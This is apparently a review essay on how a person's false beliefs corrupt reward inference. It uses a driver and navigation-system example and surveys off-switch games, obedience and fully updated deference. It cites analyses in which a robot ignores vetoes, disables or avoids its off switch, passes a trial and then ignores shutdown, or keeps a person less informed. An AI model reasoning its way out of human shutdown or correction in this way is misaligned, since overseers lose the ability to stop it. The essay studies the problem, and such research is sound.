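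The system predicts that he will count the bridge road as 15 minutes better than the valley road under "wants speed", and 15 minutes worse under "wants scenery". Since 15 × 2/15 = 2, the probability that he takes the valley road is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12, if he wants speed, and about 0.88 if he wants scenery. Each valley trip therefore multiplies the odds on "wants scenery" by e², or about 7.4. The probability of "wants speed" falls from 90% to 55% after one valley trip, to 14% after two and to about 2% after three.

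If the system now starts choosing the route, it will take the valley road every day, which takes 15 minutes longer on average than the bridge. He would do slightly better choosing for himself. If he follows the Boltzmann formula, he takes the bridge on about one trip in eight, and his average trip lasts 28 minutes.

The error also affects other trips. Suppose the system has to choose a holiday route for the driver, either a motorway that takes 20 minutes or a coast road that takes 40 and is as scenic as the road he chose before. It takes the coast road, because it values the views at nearly 30 minutes of extra driving. Copying his past choices would not have caused this mistake, but people build machines that learn objectives so that the machines can act when there are no past choices to copy.

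### Beliefs that the model leaves out

The first premise is true of inverse reward design and assistance games as researchers usually define them. A designer could build dynamics that differ from the real ones into the behavioural model, for instance by programming the navigation system to model local drivers as expecting the bridge to be closed 35% of the time. That would prevent the error here. But the designer would have to know about the driver's mistake beforehand, and the system would keep using the 35% figure after the driver had learned the truth.

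The trial with slippery ground supports the second premise for comparisons, corrections and obstacles. Beliefs also affect the reward functions that people write by hand. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that these functions often mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. If the driver typed "avoid the bridge" into the system's settings, he would be writing down a means, chosen because of a false belief, as if it were an end. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture of the two kinds of goal leads to severe misalignment, in that a machine that optimises the mixed function does badly by the true one.

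### How a belief turns into a preference

The third premise can be checked exactly in the driver's case. Suppose that the system considers every possible value for the scenery instead of only two objectives. Let w be that value in minutes, and let q be the closure rate the driver believes in. He compares 10 + 100q minutes on the bridge road with 30 on the valley road. The system thinks he is comparing 15 minutes with 30 − w. The two comparisons produce the same behaviour when

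w = 100 · (q − 0.05)

Each percentage point by which he overestimates the closure rate thus adds one minute to the value of scenery that the system infers. At q = 0.35 the inferred value is 30 minutes, and a driver who valued the scenery that much and knew the true closure rate would behave identically.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives a general version of this result for people who compare short clips of behaviour. If their choices rest on wrong transition probabilities, the machine recovers a reward function that makes those choices look right under the true probabilities. A policy trained on that reward function is optimal under the person's beliefs but may not be optimal in reality. If the machine adds up the rewards within each clip, it learns to reward the mistaken step itself, even with unlimited data of the right sort. In the paper's example, it learns a high reward for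 moving left from the leftmost cell, although that move leads nowhere and earns a negative reward.

Spizzirri (2026) makes a philosophical version of the point in *The Specification Trap*. The same choice may express an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data can show which. This claim is too strong for misunderstandings if "behavioural data" includes what people do after someone shows them the facts. It holds for the driver as long as the system only watches him make the same trip.

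The system may also treat the mistake as noise. Suppose it considers only "wants speed" and estimates β from the driver's trips. A person who wants speed and knows the closure rate should prefer the bridge, so any positive β makes the valley road less than 50% likely. The best fit to a driver who takes the valley road 88% of the time is therefore β = 0, which models him as choosing at random even though he chooses quite consistently.

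### More trips, more confidence

As data accumulate, a posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts the data best, even if every hypothesis is wrong. This is why the fourth premise holds for the driver. He takes the valley road on 88% of trips, as "wants scenery" predicts, whereas "wants speed" predicts 12%. After ten trips, nine through the valley and one over the bridge, the probability of "wants speed" is about one in a million. Once the true objective is this improbable, a machine gains little by planning cautiously across several objectives.

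The next table shows the probability of "wants speed" after an unbroken run of valley trips, for the original settings and two alternatives.

| Valley trips | Original settings | Prior of 99.9% on speed | β halved to 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 55% | 99% | 77% |
| 2 | 14% | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 2% | 71% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 4% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 2% |

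A stronger prior delays the error by a few days but does not prevent it.

The fourth premise is not true of every false belief. If the driver thought the bridge was closed 18% of the time, he would expect the bridge road to take 28 minutes and would choose it slightly more often than the valley road. The evidence would then favour "wants speed" in the long run, though more slowly than if he knew the true rate. He would be indifferent between the roads if he believed the closure rate was 20%. With these two objectives, more data misleads the system only when he believes the rate is higher than that, because the wrong objective then predicts his choices better. If the system considers every value of w, though, any mistake about the rate leads it to a wrong value, because w is zero only when q is 5%.

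The calculation also assumes that the driver's belief stays fixed. A real driver might revise his estimate after crossing the bridge and finding it open, but he would learn slowly because he crosses it only about once in eight trips.

### How wrong the inferred objective can be

An inferred objective may be slightly wrong without doing much harm, so it matters how its error grows with the error in the person's beliefs. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a machine using any of the common behavioural models must assume the right dynamics to be guaranteed an objective with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They wrote that the optimal policies would presumably be similar if the assumed dynamics were nearly right, but left that case for later work.

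A year later, Skalse and Abate gave a less reassuring answer in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two objectives by how differently the objectives rank policies. This measure, a STARC metric, is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. Almost all pairs of objectives have a distance close to 0.5, meaning they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one objective instead of the other will lose little, even in the worst case.

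Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics behind a person's behaviour differ even slightly from those the machine assumes, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. The theorem applies to any behavioural model in which people respond only to the average reward that each action brings under the dynamics they have in mind. Such models include perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model, and maximum causal entropy, another common model in which people combine reward with randomness.

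The proof relies on the fact that different rewards can have the same average. Suppose an action leads to outcome A with probability p and to outcome B otherwise. A person who believes this behaves the same way under any two reward functions that agree on

p · R(A) + (1 − p) · R(B)

If the real probability is q rather than p, two reward functions with the same average under p can have any averages under q, because R(A) and R(B) can be chosen to set the averages under p and q independently.

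Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which a walker can step up, down, left or right. On slippery ground, a step to the right goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. One possible objective gives 1 point for any movement to the right, straight or diagonal. Another takes away 1 point for a straight step to the right and gives 2 for a diagonal one. Both reverse these scores for movement to the left and give nothing for straight steps up or down. On slippery ground, a step to the right earns 1 point on average under either objective, so a walker who expects to slip behaves identically under both. But the ground is actually firm, so the second objective favours going left. If a walker with that objective wrongly thinks the ground is slippery, he goes right, and a machine that assumes he knows the ground is firm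 wrongly infers that his objective favours going right.

Tiny errors can have the same effect if enough depends on them. In the driver's case, the inferred value of scenery is the time lost to a closure multiplied by the error in his estimate. If a closed bridge delayed him by 3,000 minutes instead of 100, an error of one percentage point would produce the same false scenery value of 30 minutes. The theorem covers every possible reward function, including those in which the misjudged event outweighs everything else.

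The theorem's breadth also limits its practical implications. It is a worst-case result, so one bad pair of objectives rules out a guarantee, even if most pairs cause no trouble. It describes what a machine learns from unlimited data and assumes that any reward function is possible. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that restricting the set of reward functions could remove the bad pairs, but the designer would have to be sure that the set still contained the true objective. They also mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that is meant to be more robust to wrong dynamics.

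### A more hopeful bound and the dispute about it

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they first prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the machine to infer a badly wrong objective. In their proof, the person differs from the model only in tiny regions around the actions the machine observes. They consider this construction adversarial and unlikely in practice.

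Their main theorem limits the error under two assumptions. Let θ be the parameters of the true objective and θ̃ the machine's estimate. Let D be the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then the expected squared error satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

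One assumption is that a single objective fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the objective's parameters change, by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D:

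D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount rate and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. If the assumptions hold, a small false belief can therefore cause only a small error. The limit is loose for long tasks, since 1 / (1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. It also applies to the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing the false belief to a quarter of its size. The number of demonstrations does not appear in either formula, so more data from the same person does not tighten the limit, although giving the machine a better model of the person does.

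Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulation. On three grids, a simulated person underestimated how often moves went astray, which was 30% of the time. In versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the simulated player misjudged the thrusters. In both settings, the error in the inferred objective grew steadily with the gap between the person and the machine's model of them. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, and as they moved the machine's model towards that policy, the error in the inferred objective shrank. The crashes might reflect slow reflexes as much as false beliefs, so this test is better evidence about human error in general than about false beliefs.

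Skalse and Abate (2024) dispute both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions and their measure of error. The first assumption, that one objective fits the behaviour best, fails in most real cases because several objectives usually fit equally well. They call the second, strong log-concavity, opaque and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds. They also object to measuring error as the distance between parameters, because this distance can be tiny for two objectives that rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying an objective by a very small positive number and by a very small negative number produces such a pair.

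Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They present unique identification as a simplifying assumption and suggest better measures of distance for future work. They also describe a three-by-three grid that violates log-concavity, where going up from the centre is best when the objective's parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different ranges of objectives. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown objective was a single number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. The driver's case is similar when w is the only unknown, and the error is then exactly proportional to the false belief. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including those with extreme stakes, which a fixed R_max rules out. A designer with good reason to think the objective has a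 simple, known form can expect small misconceptions to do little damage. That would not help the driver, whose estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points. A designer also has no simple way to tell whether the assumptions behind Hong and colleagues' limit hold, and Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the limit when those assumptions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences "without knowing it".

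### When no inference would be better

Watching a person can leave a machine with a less accurate estimate of the objective than it started with. The driver's navigation system gave the true objective a probability of 90% before his first trip and 2% after his third. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern in simulations with several kinds of bias. They measured the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gives the true objective. For the navigation system, this loss rises from about 0.1 to 3.8 over the three trips.

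Chan and colleagues simulated people because a real person's objective can't be observed and compared with what the machine infers. They started from the formula that a perfect planner uses and changed one part at a time. Two of the changes gave the simulated person false beliefs about the dynamics: one made the person over- or underestimate how random the world was, and the other made the person overestimate the chance of either good or bad outcomes. The machine calculated exact posteriors over 64 possible objectives in 20 randomly generated environments. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to keep its prior.

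When the machine knew the bias, however, biased people often revealed more about their objectives than perfectly rational ones. In one example, a frozen lake has a hole and two rewards. A rational person near the hole moves away from it whichever reward is worth more. An optimist, who underestimates the danger, heads straight for the larger reward and so shows which one it is. The machine often did much better than with the Boltzmann model even when it knew only the type of bias and not its exact strength. False beliefs therefore need not ruin reward learning, but the benefit in these simulations came from a correct model of the bias, which the researchers supplied.

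### Assuming more noise

One response is to lower β, which makes the system treat people's choices as less reliable. The last column of the table shows that with β halved, the system needs six valley trips instead of three to reach 2%. Each trip still counts as evidence for "wants scenery", because at any positive β the probability of taking the valley road is above 50% under "wants scenery" and below 50% under "wants speed", where it is the worse choice. The system avoids the error only at β = 0, where it cannot learn from anyone's choices.

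Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that if the aim is to recover the person's full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β but no other kind of misspecification. A designer therefore cannot use β to make up for an error in the assumed beliefs. Assuming more noise makes the machine slower to settle on a wrong objective, which is useful if someone is likely to notice the error, but it also makes the machine slower to learn from people who are right.

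### An alarm for when nothing fits

A designer could also have the system check whether any of its objectives predicts the person well, and stop if none does. This works in some cases. Suppose the system considers only "wants speed", and the driver takes the valley road on 18 of 20 trips. Even a driver choosing at random would take it that often in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20 trips, so the system has good reason to suspect its model.

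Once "wants scenery" is on the list of objectives, the data look as expected, because that objective predicts between 17 and 18 valley trips out of 20. The estimate of β shows no problem either. With scenery worth 30 minutes, the value that best fits his behaviour in the long run is 2/15, which the system assumed from the start.

Adding objectives makes such an alarm less useful. Skalse and Abate note that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits the Boltzmann model perfectly under some reward function. If the machine allows every reward function, then no pattern of choices in a fixed setting can trigger the alarm, whatever the person believes. With a short list of objectives, the alarm can sound in more cases, but the list is more likely to omit what the person wants.

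Observing the driver in other places would help more than watching the same trip again. Suppose he also chooses between a motorway that takes 15 minutes and a coast road that takes 30 and has views as good as the valley's, and he knows both times. He takes the motorway 88% of the time. Neither "wants scenery" nor "wants speed" fits both these trips and the valley trips, so the alarm sounds. But if the designer had included an objective such as "dislikes bridges", it would fit both sets of trips and the alarm would stay silent. Even when the alarm sounds, it shows only that some part of the model is wrong, which could be the list of objectives, the assumed noise or the assumed beliefs. Someone still has to think of checking what the driver believes about the bridge.

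### Beliefs as one more unknown

A Bayesian might reply that the argument applies to bad modelling, not to Bayesian inference itself. If the machine does not know what the driver believes, it should put a probability distribution over his beliefs as well as his objective, and replace P(c | r) with P(c | r, b). This is correct as a defence of Bayesian inference, because Bayes' theorem works with whatever hypotheses the designer provides, and the designer can include "wants speed and thinks the bridge is often closed".

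Even if the reply is correct, the argument still holds for uncertainty-only methods. The extended machine can represent the possibility that the driver is mistaken only because it has a belief model. No amount of uncertainty about the objective alone would let it do so. Someone has to decide that drivers may be wrong about closures and add beliefs about closures to the model. Even then, the system may be unable to tell which explanation is right, because a driver who wants speed and believes the closure rate is 35% takes the valley road exactly as often as one who wants scenery and knows the true rate.

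If the system asks the driver which road he would like, he may answer "the valley" because he still thinks the bridge is often closed. If the fifth premise holds in general, the same false belief can make asking and deferring fail, though they are supposed to make an uncertain machine safe. The sixth premise applies even to a system that works out that he wants speed. If it starts taking the bridge, he might object or switch it off because his estimate is still 35%.

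## Why asking and deferring do not expose the mistake

The fifth premise concerns two safeguards of an uncertain machine: asking people what they want, and letting them veto its plans.

### Questions about goals and questions about facts

Suppose the navigation system has seen the driver take the valley road once, so it gives "wants speed" a probability of 55%. If it had to choose now, it would take the bridge, which is the better road for him. But it can first ask, "Which road do you prefer?" It interprets answers with the same Boltzmann formula it uses for trips. The answer "the valley" would lower the probability of "wants speed" to 14%, and "the bridge" would raise it to 90%. Since the answer would determine which road it takes, the system calculates that asking will save him the equivalent of about 5 minutes on the next trip.

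The driver's false belief leads him to answer "the valley" 88% of the time, and the system then takes the slower road. Asking him makes the trip about 13 minutes longer on average.

A better question would be "Do you want to arrive quickly or enjoy the views?" He would answer "quickly", because his mistake about the bridge does not affect that preference. The fifth premise is therefore not true of every question. But the system has to ask early and give the answer enough weight. After ten trips, the system's probability that he wants speed is about one in a million. If it assumes that people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, his answer raises that probability only to about one in 50,000. The question also has to leave out anything he is wrong about. "Would you like to avoid the bridge?" sounds like a question about his goals, but he would say yes because of his false belief.

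The most useful question would be, "How often do you think the bridge is closed?" To decide whether a question is worth asking, the system compares the best it can do with the answer and the best it can do without it:

value of a question = E[best expected result after the answer] − best expected result now

The system's model assumes that the driver knows the true closure rate, so it predicts he will answer "5%" under either objective, and asking him has no value. If asking takes even a second of his time, staying silent is better under this model. If he volunteered that the rate was 35%, the system could only treat this as a slip, because none of its hypotheses allow him to believe that.

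Published models have the same limit. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot observes the state of the world and the person's orders. Only the person's reward parameters are hidden from it, so it has no reason to ask about anything else.

### The off-switch game

The case for deferring rests on a small model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act at once, or switch itself off, which gives the person 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either permit it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the person, but only the person knows U.

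A rational person who knows U permits the action when U is positive and presses the off switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while acting at once is worth the average of U and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot gives nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

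The argument depends on the veto being linked to U. If the person permitted good and bad actions with the same probability p, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

In a hypothetical case, an action is worth 15 points with probability 0.8 and −30 points with probability 0.2. The machine can act alone, defer to an informed person, or defer to a person whose false belief makes many good actions look dangerous. The mistaken person permits 40% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

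| What the machine does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 | 6 |
| Waits for an informed person | 0.8 × 15 | 12 |
| Waits for the mistaken person | 0.8 × 0.4 × 15 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 | 3.6 |

An informed person's veto doubles the value of the action by preventing the bad outcomes. The mistaken person also blocks most of the bad actions, but blocks so many good ones that waiting for approval is worth less than acting without it.

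More generally, if a person permits a fraction g of good actions and a fraction b of bad ones, waiting is worth 12g − 6b. This exceeds 6 only when b is less than 2g − 1. Someone who permits fewer than half of the good actions is not worth waiting for in this case, even if they block every bad one. Someone who permits 90% of the good actions is worth waiting for unless they also permit at least 80% of the bad ones. A false belief weakens the case for deferring only to the extent that it makes the person block good actions or permit bad ones.

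### Ignoring the error or modelling it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that people make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To represent error, they use a Boltzmann-rational person. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

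Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of vetoes that depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if vetoes were random. If the person on average becomes less likely to permit an action as its value rises, the first term is negative and the robot never waits. A false belief can have this effect, as when the driver vetoes the bridge more often than the valley although the bridge is better for him.

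The Boltzmann model can't represent the mistaken person in the table, who permits only 40% of good actions, because any value of β implies that people permit a good action more than half the time. A machine that assumed the person was informed but erratic, with β = 1/15, would expect 8.1 points from waiting, so it would wait, but it would get 3.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the Boltzmann assumption and analyses the game for a robot that cannot always trust the person to be rational and can therefore lose its reason to wait.

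The designer faces a dilemma, because a machine that does not account for the person's error defers to it, while one that models the error correctly has less reason to defer. In the hypothetical case, the mistaken person's objection lowers the probability that the action is good only from 80% to 75%, so going ahead is still worth 3.75 points on average. A machine that knew the person's error rates and was free to ignore the veto would therefore ignore it every time. Benavoli and colleagues proved that uncertainty is necessary for keeping a robot under the supervision of a boundedly rational person. It is not sufficient, however, since the hypothetical machine is uncertain and would still disable the switch.

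Acting alone has a higher expected value than waiting, 6 against 3.6, if the action is good with probability 80%. But that probability is the machine's own estimate, and people want an off switch partly because such estimates can be wrong. If the real probability were below about 73%, the person would do better with the mistaken veto than with no veto. At 50%, acting alone would lose 7.5 points on average, while waiting would break even.

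A designer could make a robot defer more by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but, past a certain point, reduced how much it achieved for the person. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience to fallible people

Milli and colleagues study a similar trade-off where the person gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the person gets from the robot's choices, compared with a robot that follows every order.

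If the robot's model is right, it does at least as well on average by choosing its own action as by obeying. The best robot uses all the orders so far to work out a posterior over objectives, then picks the action with the highest average reward, and the ordered action is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

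The proof requires a correct posterior. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that a person might care about, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and the person was sometimes worse off than with a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. They recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few and making sure that approximations err towards obedience.

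"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a test for a wrong model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the paper's simulations. For each situation, it checks whether the objective that best fits the person's first order would have led it to choose the ordered action. A robot that estimates objectives this way, by maximum likelihood, should almost always agree with a first order if its model is adequate. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying after the trial.

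Like the alarm for the navigation system, this test would miss the driver's mistake, because the hypothesis that he wants scenery explains his orders. Erring towards obedience does limit the damage, since a system that simply follows his orders leaves him no better or worse off than driving himself.

### Errors in the machine's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the off-switch result requires too much of the programmers. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows its value. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

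A robot with the typing error ranks the risky action first whether θ is 0 or 1, so learning about θ from the human's orders does not change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game earns more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot also calculates that it should ignore the instruction to shut down.

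Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the switch, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the switch would lower its total reward. If the robot can gain even a trivial amount by avoiding the switch, it does.

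Milli and colleagues propose a trial period as one reply from within the assistance-game approach. Carey responds with an example of a robot whose model of the world treats a better action and a worse one as the same. The human always picks the better one, the robot records that it predicted the choice perfectly, and after the trial period it performs the worse one every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the trial and then ignores every instruction to stop. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

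In a newer defence, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot that treats moves as deliberate signals is more responsive to people, even if they are not really trying to teach it. In their block-building task, the human cannot stop a robot that interprets moves literally if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. But their human knows the goal and how the blocks behave. A person with a false belief would gain the same control over the robot and use it to act on that belief.

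Although Carey's robots are wrong about the objective and the driver is wrong about the bridge, in both cases the machine misreads the human's instruction because its model leaves out the real explanation. A reliable shutdown module would protect the driver from a faulty navigation system, but it would also let him stop one that was correctly taking him over the bridge. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt list conditions under which an assistance-game agent never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to stop. One is that the human requests a shutdown only when one is needed, and the driver breaks that condition whenever he stops a trip over the bridge.

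### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a further objection, which applies even if the machine's model is sound. Suppose people tell a machine to let them switch it off because they know something about its true objective that it does not. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that the machine would do even better to learn the objective by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

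Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as part of a dispute between MIRI and CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI's only uncertainty about the objective is which colour that is.

When the human's belief is false, the machine can become nearly certain of the wrong objective. After three valley trips, the navigation system gives "wants speed" a probability of 2%. It plans to take the valley road and calculates a 2% chance that an informed driver would veto the plan and save 15 minutes, which is an expected saving of about 18 seconds. After ten trips, the expected saving is about a thousandth of a second, so waiting for the driver's approval no longer seems worthwhile.

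Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in the original paper. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch and learn from them before deciding whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for the off-switch result, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and human decisions rational enough to be informative. It also mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to build agents with incomplete preferences, which would allow shutdown without uncertainty about the objective.

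Researchers who favour assistance games have two replies. One comes from Milli and colleagues, who accept that deference should decline as a machine learns. They want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but recommend obedience for now because the models are still poor. On this view, a machine with an accurate model of what people want is right to stop deferring. This does not explain how anyone could tell an accurate model from one that is confidently wrong, like the navigation system's.

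The other reply is that people may know facts the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of the person's utility function could choose an action the person knows to be disastrous, so an off switch would still be useful. This is a good reason to defer to someone who is better informed, but not to defer to the driver about the bridge, because the system has the closure rate and he doesn't.

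### When each side knows something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extended the model to cases where neither side knows everything. The state of the world is random, and the human and the machine each receive their own observation of it. The machine then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision. Both sides want the same outcome, the human is rational, waiting carries no penalty, and both know the rules and the probabilities.

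The machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the best plan may require the machine to act without permission, even though the human is rational. Garber and colleagues construct an example in which giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

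In this example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability. The machine has obtained a piece of code that is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the machine can see which. Running the code produces these payoffs, and not running it produces 0:

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
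| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person can see only the first digit of the version. If the machine always waits, she must choose without knowing the type of code. On version 1, the four possible payoffs add up to −3, so she refuses. On version 2, she agrees. The average payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1, which is the best the pair can do. If the machine ran type A code without asking and waited only for type B, the average would drop to 5/6.

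Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the machine still always waits, she refuses on 1.0, where the payoffs add up to −4, and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average to 7/6. The pair can do better if the machine runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. Her answers stay the same, but type A code now also runs on version 1.0 and adds 1 to the total, so the average is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3. The machine can run type A code without asking because she can now block type B code on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination.

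The best plan uses waiting as a signal, since a person who knows the plan can infer from the machine's question that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the machine send her limited messages can make it wait less rather than more. In one construction, a single extra message takes the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting.

They also consider a person who ignores what the machine's waiting implies and judges only by what she has seen herself. Giving her more information can lower both their payoffs, so a machine that could choose what she sees might have a reason to keep her less informed.

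These results show that incentives to defer are fragile, though Garber and colleagues say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. In these examples, acting without permission produces the highest payoff by design. It becomes worrying if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about. The people in the main model lack some facts, but they aren't mistaken, because the probabilities they assign are correct. Garber and colleagues leave for later work the cases where humans are irrational or where the human and the machine start from different probabilities.

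### Informing first and deferring afterwards

A result in the same paper suggests a way out of the dilemma, which is for the machine to inform the person first and then accept her veto. If the machine can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers, because its own judgement adds nothing to hers once she knows what it has observed.

In the hypothetical case with the +15 and −30 outcomes, waiting was worth 12 points with an informed person and 3.6 with the mistaken one. Suppose an explanation corrects the person with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. Explaining and then waiting is worth 12q + 3.6(1 − q), which exceeds the 6 points from acting alone if q is above about 29%. The explanation doesn't have to be very reliable to make deferring worthwhile, as long as it takes little time or effort.

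The guarantee in the model rests on stronger assumptions. The machine must have enough distinct messages to report every observation it could have made, and sending them must not reduce the payoff. The person must understand the message and believe it. The two must share a payoff, so that the machine gains nothing by misleading her, and they must start with the same probabilities. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes identical starting probabilities and acknowledges that this is unlikely to hold in practice. It does not hold for the driver, who starts with 35% while the system starts with 5%. If he trusted the system only enough to move halfway to its figure, he would reach 20%, where the two roads seem equally good to him, and he would be as likely to veto the bridge as to allow it.

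The machine's information also has to be true, since a confident explanation from a mistaken machine could lead a person who would have used the veto well to use it badly. The machine must also be able to detect that the person needs the information. An uncertainty-only system models the driver as already knowing the closure rate, so it calculates that neither telling him the rate nor asking him has any value.

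## Inferring beliefs and goals together

A belief model gives the navigation system a way to represent a driver who is wrong about closures. Alongside the objective r, the machine keeps a second unknown, b, for what the person believes about the world, and updates both with each signal c:

P(r, b | c) ∝ P(c | r, b) · P(r, b)

To calculate P(c | r, b), the machine works out what each option would be worth to a person with objective r if the world were as b describes it, and enters these values into the Boltzmann formula. It then finds the probability of each objective by summing over all the beliefs the person might hold. When the machine acts, it combines the inferred objective with the real dynamics, so it may get people what they want in a way they would have rejected.

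Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that also estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Modellers in both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. But inverse reinforcement learning normally takes those beliefs to be true, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes. Rawat and Rust also describe a real application close to the driver's case, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing routes. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

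### A third explanation for the valley road

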